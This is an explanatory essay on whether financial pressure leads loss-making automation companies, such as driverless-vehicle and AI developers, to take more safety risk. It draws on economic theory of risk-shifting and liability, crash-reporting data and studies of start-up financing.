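# Do loss-making companies that bet on automation take more safety risk?

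## Which companies are meant, and what counts as safety risk?

A loss-making company is one whose operating costs exceed its revenue. Many developers of automated technology, including makers of driverless taxis and large AI models, have lost money for years, and investors have kept funding them because they expect the technology to become profitable. Drug developers and some financial start-ups are financed the same way. Regulators, insurers and people who share the road with driverless taxis have reason to care whether this kind of financing makes a company's products more dangerous.

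The argument that loss-making companies take more safety risk starts with a company that is losing money, has cash for only a few more months, and owes nearly all of its market value to something it has not yet built. If it launches early and the launch goes well, its investors make a lot of money. If it launches early and hurts someone, it may fail, but it was likely to fail anyway, and limited liability means its owners can lose only what they invested. A profitable incumbent (an established company whose existing business makes money without the new technology) would risk that business by launching early. On this argument, of two companies building the same product, the one running out of money will test less, launch sooner, and hurt more people per mile driven or patient treated.

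The claim is that losing money causes these companies to take more safety risk. If that is true, the same company with the same engineers would have waited if it had another three years of funding. Many accidents at loss-making companies wouldn't establish this, and neither would a higher accident rate if something else about young companies could explain the difference.

### Losses, runway and valuation

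The company in that story has three separate problems. It has current losses, a short runway (how long its money will last at the current rate of spending), and a capability-dependent valuation, meaning that most of its price depends on a technical capability it has yet to deliver. Losses are the easiest of these to look up and probably the least informative.

Loss-making companies are common. According to Gu and Lev's *When A Loss Isn't Really A Loss*, 46% of US public companies reported an annual loss in 2019, as did 70% of high-tech and science-based companies, even though the economy was booming. Denis and McKeon, in *Persistent Operating Losses and Corporate Financial Policies*, found that losses continue for a median of four years. The published version, *Persistent negative cash flows, staged financing, and the stockpiling of cash balances* (2021), adds that companies with negative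 cash flow now tend to sell shares often and build up cash from the proceeds. A company can therefore lose money every year without coming close to running out of cash.

Some losses reflect investment rather than bad business. Accounting rules treat much spending on research and software as a cost in the year it happens, but they treat a factory as an asset. As a result, a company that is investing heavily can report the same loss as one that is losing customers. University at Buffalo's *In business, all losses are not alike* (2023) describes research on this distortion.

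A company's loss can mean its operating loss, which is the amount by which operating costs exceed revenue, or its cash burn, which is the amount by which cash spent exceeds cash received. Suppose a hypothetical maker of delivery robots has $200 million in revenue and $500 million in operating costs in one year. Its operating loss is $300 million. But $150 million of those costs were shares given to staff, which used no cash. Customers also paid $80 million in advance for next year's deliveries, and the company spent $30 million on new robots, which its accountants will charge to later years. Its cash burn is therefore 300 − 150 − 80 + 30, or $100 million.

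Its net loss, the final accounting figure, is $1.2 billion. The company had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. Investors valued the company more highly during the year, so the shares behind the notes rose in value. The accountants had to record the $900 million rise as a loss, although no cash changed hands. The company has $400 million in the bank, enough for four years at its present cash burn. Dividing the bank balance by the net loss would wrongly give four months, largely because the net loss includes that $900 million.

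Real accounts contain gaps of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, the AI developer Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly from a charge on convertible notes, and held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had an operating loss of $7.8 billion in the first half of 2025, according to *OpenAI posts US$7.8b operating loss despite US$4.3b revenue in 1H25* (DIGITIMES). It burned $2.5 billion in cash over the same six months, less than a third of the operating loss, and ended the period with about $17.5 billion, according to *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* (Reuters, 2025).

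Runway is also hard to estimate. OpenAI had $17.5 billion in June 2025, after burning $2.5 billion in the first half of the year. At that rate the money would last three and a half years. But OpenAI planned to burn $8.5 billion over the whole year, which left $6 billion for the second half, and at that rate the money would last about a year and a half. It ended the year with more cash than it had in June because new money came in faster than it was spent. Quartz (2026) put its assets at just over $50 billion, roughly half of them in cash. A runway is short only if investors are unlikely to extend it, and outsiders can rarely know that in advance.

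### Four types of company

The three conditions come apart in practice. Imagine four companies that are all working on driverless lorries.

The cash-poor start-up spends $10 million a month and has $60 million left. Its investors will put in more if a lorry completes a route with nobody in the cab. The second company is a unit inside a rich parent. It loses $1 billion a year, but the parent earns twenty times that and can cover the loss for as long as its directors are willing. The third sells ordinary lorries at a profit, but its shares trade at several times what the lorry business alone is worth, because shareholders expect it to sell driverless ones. The fourth is an incumbent that also sells ordinary lorries at a profit. Its share price is ordinary for a lorry maker, and it would survive if driverless lorries never worked.

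| Invented company | Losing money now | Short runway | Valuation rests on an undelivered capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-poor start-up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss-making unit of a rich parent | Yes | No, while the parent pays | Mostly no |
| Profitable company priced for a future product | No | No | Yes |
| Incumbent that does not need the product | No | No | No |

Comparing the start-up with the incumbent teaches us little because they differ in every column. The companies in the middle are more useful. If the rich parent's unit cuts as many corners on safety as the start-up, a shortage of cash can't be the explanation. If the profitable company with the inflated share price cuts corners and the rich parent's unit doesn't, the valuation is the more likely cause, and a regulator who looked for losses would have been watching the wrong company.

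Companies also move between rows. Just after a start-up closes a large funding round, it has the same engineers, lorries and losses as before, but it can operate for several more years before running out of cash. Comparing its safety decisions before and after the round would be better than most comparisons between companies, though not perfect, since investors tend to put money in just after the technology has improved.

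Even a rich parent may close the unit if progress is slow, and the people who run the unit know this. To them, a deadline from headquarters could feel much like running out of money. The table can't show whether the two affect them in the same way, so that question needs other evidence.

### What counts as safety risk

Safety risk here means the chance and size of harm to users, workers or the public. It does not include investors' losses, however large. A company takes more safety risk when it makes choices that raise either the chance or the size of harm, such as removing the second operator from a vehicle, skipping a round of tests, or selling a product for uses it has not checked.

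A company can defraud investors without creating a safety risk. If it fakes a demonstration video to raise money and the machine never leaves the laboratory, it has cheated the people who bought its shares but endangered nobody. Fraud and safety risk occur together when the company sells the faked capability to people who rely on it. The safety risk then comes from relying on a product that doesn't work, and it would be just as great if the investors had known the truth.

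Honest technical failure is harder to separate from risk-taking. A company can run every test a careful competitor would and still release a product with a fault nobody foresaw. People are harmed, but the company took no more risk than its competitor did. A reckless company can also get lucky and have a clean record, which draws less notice. The fair way to judge a decision is by what the company knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. That takes internal documents, which usually become public only after an accident, so most comparisons count harm instead.

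The claim also compares companies with each other. Even if a driverless taxi crashes less than human drivers do, its developer might still be taking more risk than a rival with the same technology.

### What a fair comparison needs

Counts of harm can mislead, even for self-driving cars, which have the best public data of any automated technology. Under the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, named manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes of automated vehicles, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. The published counts therefore aren't adjusted for exposure, the amount of activity in which a crash could have happened, and a company with many crashes may have driven many more miles. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, extend the point to other AI systems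 in use, where a model with more users will have more failures even if it is no less reliable.

Dividing by miles driven gives a reliable rate only when a company has driven enough of them. Suppose careful operation leads to one death per 100 million miles. A careful young company that has driven 5 million miles has a 95% chance of a record with no deaths, but a company ten times as dangerous still has a 61% chance of one. If the careful company does cause a single death, its measured rate will be twenty times its true rate. Lin and colleagues, drawing on earlier statistical work, say it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate differences in severe outcomes. The companies with short records are mostly young and loss-making, so luck distorts their rates most.

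The companies being compared must also have the same reporting duties. The US order requires a report when a fully automated system is in use and a crash either causes property damage above a threshold or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. For driver-assistance systems, where a human must stay attentive, neither of those is enough by itself. Some companies also hear about far more of their crashes than others, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced data links may report more crashes than one without them simply because it learns of more. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks late, from a social media post, and of another after a month, when federal investigators got in touch. Raw crash counts will therefore tend to favor an established carmaker that sells driver assistance over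 a loss-making robotaxi company whose cars have cameras on every corner.

Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of fifteen recommendations from researchers at universities, insurers and self-driving companies, cites national estimates that fewer than half of human crashes involving injury or property damage are reported to the police. Automated fleets, by contrast, report damage as minor as scratches. When IIHS (2026), a road-safety institute funded by US insurers, reviewed the federal records, it excluded 25% because the event was off public roads, a human was driving, or there had been no crash. It judged 78% of the rest milder than anything people usually report to the police. That leaves about 165 of every 1,000 records fit for comparison.

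The technology and the conditions should be similar too. California long required companies to report disengagements, when the automated system stops driving during a test and a human takes over. Each company picked its own vehicles and routes, and could improve its figure by testing on empty roads, so journalists and investors who ranked companies by these figures could be misled. Statistical adjustment can correct for some of these differences. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, a study of one manufacturer's quarterly crash rates, controlled for road type and driver age. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs* proposes splitting the data by the conditions that affect risk. Both methods work only if the conditions were recorded.

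New companies attempt new things, and new things go wrong more often whoever does them. An incumbent that has never put a driverless lorry on the road has had no accidents with one, but that doesn't show it is more careful than a start-up that has. Comparing companies at the same stage, such as the first million miles without a human in the cab, would help, but it would hide part of the effect of financial pressure if shortage of money is what pushed the start-up to remove the human in the first place. It is better to ask separately whether financial pressure makes companies attempt riskier projects and whether it makes them run a given project less carefully.

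The date when a company's finances are measured also matters, because an accident can drive away investors and bring lawsuits. A company that looks short of money a year after a crash may have been financially comfortable the day before it.

### Cases chosen because something went wrong

Most of what the public knows about risky companies comes from disasters. When investigators of a crash find that the company was short of money, the shortage seems to explain the crash.

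The political scientist Barbara Geddes criticized this kind of reasoning in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), arguing that looking only at successes yields half the information needed. She tested the belief that repressing trade unions helps poor countries to grow. Scholars had studied fast growers, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, and found repression in all of them. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on a four-point scale of repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. In East Asia alone, repression accounted statistically for 56% of the variation in growth. In the wider set it accounted for 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries repressed their unions just as often, but scholars had left them out because they were trying to explain success.

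The same arithmetic applies to companies. In 2019, 70% of American high-tech and science-based companies reported a loss, so if losses made no difference to safety, we would expect about seven in ten of those that hurt people to be losing money. A sample of only harmful companies leaves out the ones that were just as short of cash but hurt nobody, which few people write about. Choosing cases from a regulator's list of investigations doesn't fix this, because regulators investigate where harm has already occurred. Geddes found the same bias in studies that picked countries by region, since East Asia was growing unusually fast.

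She cautioned that her simple test could not prove the union theory false, and a biased set of accidents doesn't disprove the claim about loss-making companies either. Individual cases can also provide evidence that counts can't. For example, an email in which a manager cancels a month of testing because a funding round closes in March is evidence that money can affect safety in that way. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether managers at profitable companies write similar emails about a product launch. To learn that, a researcher would have to choose companies by their finances, before knowing which of them had accidents, and then follow them all.

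## Why might a company with little to lose spend less on safety?

The economic argument that a company with little to lose will neglect safety comes from an argument about lenders. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, asked why an entrepreneur can't put up $10,000, borrow $100 million and own all of a large company. They answered that nobody would lend the money, because such an owner would be tempted by projects with a huge payoff and a small chance of success. The owner would keep most of the gain if the project worked, while the lenders would bear most of the loss if it failed. Economists call this risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling compared it to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a small stake.

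Suppose a company must repay its lenders $100 million in a year's time and can choose between two projects. The first will certainly pay $110 million, which leaves $10 million for the owners. The second has a 20% chance of paying $250 million and an 80% chance of paying $20 million, an average of $66 million. The owners prefer the second project because they would get $150 million one time in five and nothing otherwise, an average of $30 million. The lenders' average falls from $100 million to $36 million. Of the $64 million they lose on average, $20 million goes to the owners and the other $44 million is value the second project destroys.

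Jensen and Meckling argued that lenders will pay less for a company's debt if they expect the owner to gamble, so the owner ends up bearing the cost and has a reason to accept covenants (conditions in the loan contract) and outside monitoring. A pedestrian hit by the company's lorry never negotiated with the company, so she had no chance to demand payment for the risk or inspect the brakes.

This matters for start-ups because many have few loans, and an owner who has borrowed nothing has no lenders to shift risk onto. For a start-up funded by selling shares, the theory applies to safety mainly because injured strangers, like lenders, can end up being owed money the company cannot pay.

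### Gambling for resurrection

The temptation to take risks is greatest when a company already owes more than it owns. Its shares are worthless unless something very good happens, so the owners lose nothing by "gambling for resurrection", which means taking a bad bet with a small chance of a big win.

The usual example is the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s, which took deposits and lent the money as home mortgages. High interest rates made hundreds of them insolvent. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, puts the number at 415 at the end of 1982. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the fund that insured their deposits had only $6.3 billion. The government let most of them stay open, and new laws let them make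 riskier loans. Mortgages fell from 78% of the industry's assets in 1981 to 56% in 1986, as savings and loans put money into property development, casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms. Depositors had little reason to object, because the government had insured their money. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion.

The FDIC history doesn't support blaming desperate owners for the whole difference between $25 billion and $160 billion. Nearly 500 new savings and loans opened between 1980 and 1986, supervision was weak, and property prices in the Southwest collapsed. Healthy lenders made some of the bad loans too. The losses were also purely financial, so the episode is evidence about how insolvent companies treat other people's money, but not direct evidence about safety.

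A cash-poor lorry start-up might have a 10% chance of surviving if it finishes its safety tests before launching, because its money would probably run out first, and a 50% chance if it launches now. Launching now would also triple the chance of a fatal crash in the first year, from 1% to 3%. The 50% already accounts for that risk, so the owners would launch. With three more years of cash, the same company might have a 60% chance of surviving if it tested first, so the owners would wait. Even a company with no debts can be in the first position if it faces a funding deadline.

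### When a company can't pay for the harm

A company has too little reason to be careful if it is small compared with the harm it could do, even if it isn't near failure. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses $30,000, the same as if he had caused $30,000 of damage, so the other $70,000 gives him no extra reason to be careful. Someone who can't pay in full for the harm he causes is called judgment-proof.

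Shavell separated two decisions that are distorted when a company has little to lose: whether to do something dangerous at all, and how carefully to do it. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

The second decision comes down to a simple condition. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and cuts the probability of an accident from *p* to *q*, and the accident would do harm *H*. On average the precaution prevents (*p* − *q*)*H* of harm, so it is worthwhile for society if

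*c* < (*p* − *q*)*H*.

A company whose assets *A* are smaller than *H* can lose only *A*. For its owners the precaution is worthwhile only if

*c* < (*p* − *q*)*A*.

Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm, and a $4 million precaution would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The precaution prevents an average of $10 million of harm, so it is worthwhile for society. A company with $20 billion would have to pay the full $1 billion after an accident, so the precaution saves it an average of $10 million and it spends the $4 million. A company with $100 million can lose only that amount, so the precaution saves it an average of $1 million and it doesn't spend the $4 million.

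A company would take the precaution if it had more than $400 million in assets, because 1% of its assets would then exceed the precaution's cost. A company with $600 million would therefore take it, even though it couldn't pay for the accident in full either. The company with $100 million would still pay for any precaution that had the same effect and cost less than $1 million, but it would neglect those costing between $1 million and $10 million.

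Neither condition depends on profit, so a profitable haulage firm with $100 million would skip the precaution, while a loss-making company with $20 billion would take it. Losses matter here only because they use up assets. If a start-up raises $1 billion and loses $700 million of it, its assets fall below $400 million and its owners no longer have a reason to pay for the precaution, even though the danger hasn't changed.

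The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for every accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Shavell showed that this gives companies a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care removes their liability altogether instead of just making it less likely. If courts count our $4 million precaution as proper care, taking it eliminates the company's entire 2% chance of having to pay, and the dividing line falls to $200 million.

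| Company's assets | Average saving under strict liability | Average saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million: skips it | $2 million: skips it |
| $300 million | $3 million: skips it | $6 million: takes it |
| $600 million | $6 million: takes it | $12 million: takes it |
| $20 billion | $10 million: takes it | $20 million: takes it |

These figures are based on the assumption that victims always sue, and that courts always identify the right company and can tell whether it took the precaution. Courts may not be able to tell this with a new technology, because there may be no agreement yet on what proper care is. The table also leaves out insurance. Shavell found that a judgment-proof company has less reason to buy it, because part of the premium would cover losses the company would never have paid.

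### Future profits as something to lose

Owners can lose more than the company has today. An accident can also destroy its franchise value, the worth of future profits from its existing business. If the company with $100 million also expects future profits worth $500 million, and the accident would wipe out both, its owners have $600 million at stake. The precaution now saves them an average of $6 million, so they take it.

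The best-known evidence comes from banks, whose licenses were valuable when competition was limited. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether growing competition had reduced the value of these licenses and led banks to take more risk. The 1988 working-paper version describes a sample of 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley measured the value of a bank's license by comparing the market value of its assets with their value in its accounts. As that ratio fell, banks held less capital and took more risk with their assets. On this account, insured deposits had always given banks a reason to take risks, but they held back while they had valuable licenses to lose.

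Franchise value doesn't always restrain risk to the same degree. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied American banks from 1986 to 2003 and found that franchise value restrained risk strongly in the early years but less later, even though its average level had risen substantially. They thought this was consistent with banks holding more capital and facing tighter supervision by then. If so, the prospect of future profits matters most when little else limits a company's risk-taking, which may be true of companies selling a product that regulations don't yet adequately cover.

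A loss-making company has no current profits to protect, but it can still have a lot to lose if its valuation is high. Its investors are paying for profits they expect later, and a fatal accident could destroy those. The owners' incentive to spend on safety therefore depends on how likely they think they are to get those profits if they are careful. Suppose the company with $100 million has only a one-in-ten chance of earning its $500 million. The future profits are then worth $50 million to the owners, the precaution saves them an average of $1.5 million, and they skip it again. So a high valuation encourages care only if the company has enough money to last until the profits arrive.

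### One accident can end a small company

A $1 billion accident would cost a $20 billion company 5% of what it has, but would wipe out a company with $100 million. The small company still has too little at stake in the arithmetic above, which counts only dollars. But for a founder whose savings and career are all in one company, a 1% chance of losing everything may be far worse than the expected loss in dollars.

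In Shavell's model, an injurer who dislikes risk and has just enough to pay for the harm will presumably take more care than is worthwhile for society. An investor with shares in fifty start-ups has much less reason to worry about any one of them. Two companies with identical accounts could therefore make different choices about safety, depending on whether the founder or the investors have the final say. People who run a unit of a rich parent company also risk losing that unit. The self-driving programs at Uber and Cruise both ended after serious crashes.

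### What companies near failure actually do

These incentives can all operate at once, so we can't tell from theory alone which is strongest. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, tested risk-shifting in an industry where the risk of an investment is unusually easy to see. American oil and gas companies must report separately what they spend on exploratory wells, drilled in search of new fields or reservoirs, and on development wells, where they already know there is oil or gas. In his sample of 184 companies, 26.4% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4.3% of development wells. A well usually takes a few months at most, so a lucky strike could plausibly rescue a company in trouble.

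Exploration took a smaller share of these companies' spending as their debts grew, whereas it should have taken a larger share if their owners were gambling for resurrection. In years when a company was among the most indebted quarter of the sample, the share was lower by 21.6% of its average. In the working version, Gilje (2015), that average was 32% of investment, so the drop was about seven percentage points. The share was also lower in the year before a bankruptcy, although the data included only 16 bankruptcies.

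Gilje used the collapses in energy prices in 1998 and 2008 to rule out another explanation, that companies planning to drill safer wells were more willing to borrow. He compared companies that had started with similar debts but owned different mixes of oil and gas, so the collapses hurt some much more than others. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% for the harder-hit companies and from 4% to 18% for the others. The harder-hit companies then cut risky drilling relative to the rest.

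This is better evidence than a list of failed companies, because these companies didn't control the price of oil. *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, by Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, also found that American banks in trouble reduced both their borrowing and their measurable risk, in 1985–1994 and again in 2005–2014. But Gilje cites a 2008 study by Eisdorfer in which distressed companies invested more when uncertainty was high, as risk-shifting theory predicts.

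One reason to be careful about applying Gilje's result to driverless lorries is that he measured risk to investors' money. An exploratory well that finds nothing is a financial failure, but it needn't hurt anyone. A company short of cash might take less financial risk by giving up exploration, yet make an accident more likely by putting off replacing a worn valve on an existing well. Gilje's data wouldn't show the delayed repair.

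The second is that lenders seem to have caused much of the cut in risky drilling, which was largest at companies with bank loans, debts due soon and strict covenants. The banks in Gilje's sample didn't forbid exploration, but their loans had other conditions that a company could break if its finances got worse. A start-up funded by shareholders may have no bank monitoring it. Its investors may even want a bigger gamble, since they share in the gains and a bank doesn't. The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that companies always gamble when they are close to failing, but weaker evidence about companies without lenders.

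### Companies worth hundreds of billions

Some loss-making companies have far more money than the small firms in these examples. A typical judgment-proof defendant has few assets, like a haulier with three leased lorries. Anthropic, with the funds available to it in the third quarter of 2026, could have paid for our $1 billion accident more than a hundred times over. A company with that much money becomes judgment-proof only when the harm is enormous.

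The amount of harm that would make a company judgment-proof depends on what its valuation is made of. Imagine a company worth $300 billion, with no debts and $40 billion in the bank. The other $260 billion is what investors will pay for products it has not yet delivered. The company could pay for $5 billion of harm from its bank account, but to pay for $100 billion it would have to sell new shares just after a disaster. If the disaster cut the value of its prospects by 80%, to $52 billion, it could pay at most $92 billion. If investors lost all confidence, it would have only the $40 billion. The company therefore becomes judgment-proof somewhere between $40 billion and $300 billion of harm, depending on how much confidence investors lose. A profitable incumbent worth the same amount, with factories and steady sales of unrelated products, could probably pay more, because the accident would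 destroy less of its value.

A company that can't pay for all the harm it causes can still have a lot to lose. In the case where an accident cuts the value of its prospects by 80%, the owners lose $208 billion before the victims receive anything. That gives them a strong reason to avoid the accident if they expect to keep that value by being careful. But they have no reason to care whether the harm is $300 billion or $3 trillion, since they would lose everything either way.

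Even a profitable company can have too little financial reason to prevent an accident if the harm would exceed what the company is worth. Shavell noted that spoiled food, a drug with bad side effects, an oil spill or a release of radioactive material could exhaust even a large enterprise. Suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of harm, and a precaution would cut its probability by one in 10,000. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society. Because owners can lose no more than their company's value, it is worth at most $30 million to the owners of the $300 billion company and at most $300 million to the owners of a profitable incumbent worth $3 trillion. If the precaution costs $100 million, only the incumbent has a financial reason to pay for it, and if it costs $500 million, neither company does.

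## How do funding rounds and high valuations press on safety decisions?

A start-up with no loans can still lose its funding if its shareholders refuse to invest again. Investors in young companies usually use staged financing, which means they provide part of the money a project needs and wait for signs of progress before deciding whether to provide more.

Suppose a driverless-lorry start-up needs $1 billion to bring its product to market. Investors give it $180 million, enough for eighteen months, and agree on a milestone with the founders: a lorry must complete a 200-mile route with nobody in the cab. The engineers work towards that for a year. Raising money takes months, so the founders then start looking for more and invite investors to watch the lorry drive the route. If the demonstration goes well, investors buy new shares at a higher price and the company can carry on for another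 year or two. If it goes badly, the company may have to accept a down round, selling shares at a lower valuation than last time. Even OpenAI could face a down round, and a small start-up may find no buyers and close.

Paying a company everything at the start would lower the total cost of its project, because a company with more money in the bank finds it easier to hire people and sign up suppliers (Roth 2018, *Flexibility Versus Agency*). But investors can rarely get the money back if the project starts to look hopeless, and the founders may spend what is left on pet projects. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers 1995) studied 794 companies backed by venture capital, which funds young companies with a high chance of failure. Investors checked on companies more often in industries with heavy research spending and few physical assets. Developers of new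 technology are therefore likely to face these funding decisions more often than a chain of restaurants.

### Dressing up the demonstration

Founders have a reason to make progress look better than it is if investors base their decisions on what they see. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, modeled a founder whose investor can abandon the project partway through. To make that less likely, the founder makes short-term results look better, a practice economists call window dressing.

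Their proposed remedy was a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor can swap for shares. According to the earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), a founder financed with an ordinary mixture of loans and shares will always manipulate the results. With a convertible loan, very good results make the investor more likely to take the shares, so a founder who exaggerates risks being left with a smaller part of the company.

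Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, objects that founders who expect to lose shares when things go well have less reason to work hard. Laux's alternative is to pay founders when investors stop the project. In this model a good project always looks good, while a bad one looks good with probability *m*, which the founder can raise at some personal cost. When founders receive nothing extra for a failed project that continues, their best choice is

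*m* = (1 − *a*)(*B* − *Y*)/*k*.

Here *a* is the chance that the project is good, *B* is the founder's personal gain from continuing, *Y* is the payment for stopping, and *k* reflects how costly it is to inflate the results. Laux gives a numerical example for a closely related decision, whether to replace the founder, with *a* = 0.6, *B* = 2 and *k* = 1.6. With no exit payment, *m* would be 0.5, so half of the unsuitable founders would pass as good ones. The payment of 1.39 in the example cuts this to about 15%, and a payment of 2 would remove the motive to inflate the results.

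A company that needs a lot of outside money can't afford the full payment, because too little would be left for its investors. Laux therefore expects more manipulation when founders have little money of their own, when the next round is large, and when outsiders find the technology hard to judge, as in AI and biotechnology. Yung (2019), in *Entrepreneurial manipulation with staged financing*, found that funding a company in stages can lead to more or less manipulation than funding it all at once. So theory doesn't settle whether funding rounds make founders less honest overall.

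These models are about misled investors and don't include accidents. But some ways of making a demonstration look better would also endanger the public. The founders might remove the safety driver before the system is ready. They might also move engineers from testing the brakes in rain, which investors won't see, to making the lorry drive smoothly on the chosen route. Drug developers are similarly tempted to move a weak drug candidate into its next trial.

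### Shipping on time or waiting

Suppose a start-up can launch on time or delay for more testing. If it ships on time, it has a 60% chance of getting its next round and a 10% chance of a ruinous accident. If it delays, the chances are 30% and 2%. Success is worth *V* to the owners and requires both the funding and the absence of an accident. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that neither affects the other. The owners compare

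shipping: 0.60 × 0.90 × *V* = 0.54*V*

waiting: 0.30 × 0.98 × *V* = 0.294*V*

They ship, even though shipping makes an accident five times as likely. The size of *V* doesn't change their decision, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

The company may also have an existing business worth *F*, which an accident would destroy. It has a 90% chance of keeping *F* if it ships and a 98% chance if it waits, so it compares 0.54*V* + 0.90*F* with 0.294*V* + 0.98*F*. Waiting is better only if *F* is more than about 3.1*V*. Franchise value again restrains the company, but here it has to be very large relative to *V*. A company with an existing business worth $10 billion would wait if success were worth $2 billion and ship if it were worth $5 billion.

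| Change to the example | Start-up ships | Start-up waits | Existing business needed to make waiting better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.54*V* | 0.294*V* | More than 3.1*V* |
| 50% chance of funding after a delay | 0.54*V* | 0.49*V* | More than 0.63*V* |
| 56% chance of funding after a delay | 0.54*V* | 0.549*V* | None |
| 30% chance of an accident if it ships | 0.42*V* | 0.294*V* | More than 0.45*V* |
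| 55% chance of an accident if it ships | 0.27*V* | 0.294*V* | None |
| Funding certain either way | 0.90*V* | 0.98*V* | None |

The start-up would wait if its chance of funding after a delay were above about 55%. If the funding chances stayed the same, it would wait only if shipping carried more than a 51% risk of an accident. With these numbers, the start-up would change its decision if investors were nearly as willing to fund it late as on time, but no accident risk that a reasonable engineer would accept is high enough to have that effect.

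The last row is closest to a profitable company that pays for the project itself and has no internal deadline. Such a company would wait even if it had no existing business to lose. An incumbent may therefore be more careful than a start-up because it has more to lose, or because nobody will cut off its money if it is late.

The owners would also have more reason to wait if the start-up could sell its patents and the services of its engineers after failing to get funding. Suppose this sale would bring in *S*, provided there had been no accident. Shipping would then be worth 0.54*V* + 0.36*S*, and waiting 0.294*V* + 0.686*S*. The owners would wait if *S* were more than about three quarters of *V*, which is a lot to expect for a failed company.

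The example leaves out harm to other people, *H*. If the owners had to pay for all of it, they would wait once *H* exceeded about 3.1*V*, but a start-up that has just lost its funding can't pay that much. The example also assumes that investors care about punctuality and not about testing. If they preferred to fund a company that had finished its tests, a delay would raise the chance of funding, and funding would no longer conflict with safety.

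### A share price the company can't earn

The company with the $10 billion business became willing to ship when the new product was worth more. *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (Jensen, 2005) argues that high valuations can also put pressure on managers even without a funding deadline. Jensen, who had earlier set out the theory of risk-shifting with Meckling, was writing about companies whose shares trade far above what the business is worth, such as at twice its value or more. Their managers can't produce the results that would justify the price, except by luck. If they admit this, the price will fall and the board may look for a more confident replacement. So they delay this by buying other companies with their expensive shares and investing in projects that look like growth, and some eventually falsify the accounts.

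Jensen's main examples were established companies with real businesses. He guessed that the energy company Enron was worth about $30 billion when its shares were priced at $70 billion. He argued that its managers destroyed the $30 billion trying to defend the excess $40 billion. Nortel, a maker of telecommunications equipment, paid more than $33 billion for 19 companies between 1997 and 2001 and later shut down most of what it had bought.

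The evidence in Jensen most relevant to safety is a survey of 401 chief financial officers. Eighty percent said their companies would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet a quarterly earnings target. The question grouped maintenance with advertising, so we can't tell how many would postpone a repair. Profitable listed companies face this pressure every quarter, but a private start-up with no earnings largely escapes it.

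Jensen doesn't discuss accidents, and his examples, Enron and Nortel, both ended badly. If driverless lorries work, a company that looked absurdly expensive may turn out to have been cheap. Managers who believe this have a great deal to lose from an accident and no need to fake anything. The pressure Jensen describes starts when managers privately stop believing that the company can justify its price, which outsiders can't easily observe.

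### Why private companies can hide misconduct longer

The effect of funding rounds and high valuations on safety decisions is especially hard to observe at a company whose shares the public can't trade. *Taming Unicorns* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), by the law professor Matthew Wansley, looks at unicorns, which are private start-ups valued at more than $1 billion. At a listed company, short sellers bet that the share price will fall, so they can make money by finding bad news. After Nikola, which was developing electric lorries, went public in 2020, the short seller Nathan Anderson showed that it had faked a video of its lorry driving at speed by towing the lorry up a hill and filming it as it rolled down. Federal investigations followed, and the shares lost more than half their value. Wansley thinks the trick might never have come out if Nikola had stayed private.

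An investor who discovers such a trick at a private company can't bet against the company. The investor can decline to buy shares, but has no reason to warn anyone else, and criticizing founders in public could put off other start-ups from taking the investor's money. To raise money, the company needs only one investor who is more trusting or who likes risk. Wansley argues that managers who don't expect anyone to find out are less afraid to misbehave.

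This could apply to a lorry company that hides near misses, but short sellers look for news that will move a share price, and a near miss on a test route may not. Some safety reporting doesn't depend on the stock market, such as the American crash-reporting order, which applies to private operators too. Wansley also concedes that it isn't clear whether unicorns misbehave more than listed companies. Alexander Platt, another law professor, is more skeptical of the proposed solution. He argues that new disclosure rules probably wouldn't have prevented the scandals that made unicorns notorious, according to the University of Kansas's *'Unicorniphobia' may be a rush to regulate private companies, professor says*.

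The best data are on fraud. In *Venture Fraud*, Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 614 cases of alleged fraud at American start-ups backed by venture capital. In an average year, 0.48% of such start-ups that had raised at least $10 million were committing a fraud that later came to light. The paper cites a rate twice as high, 0.96%, for listed companies, but fraud at private companies may be more likely to go undetected.

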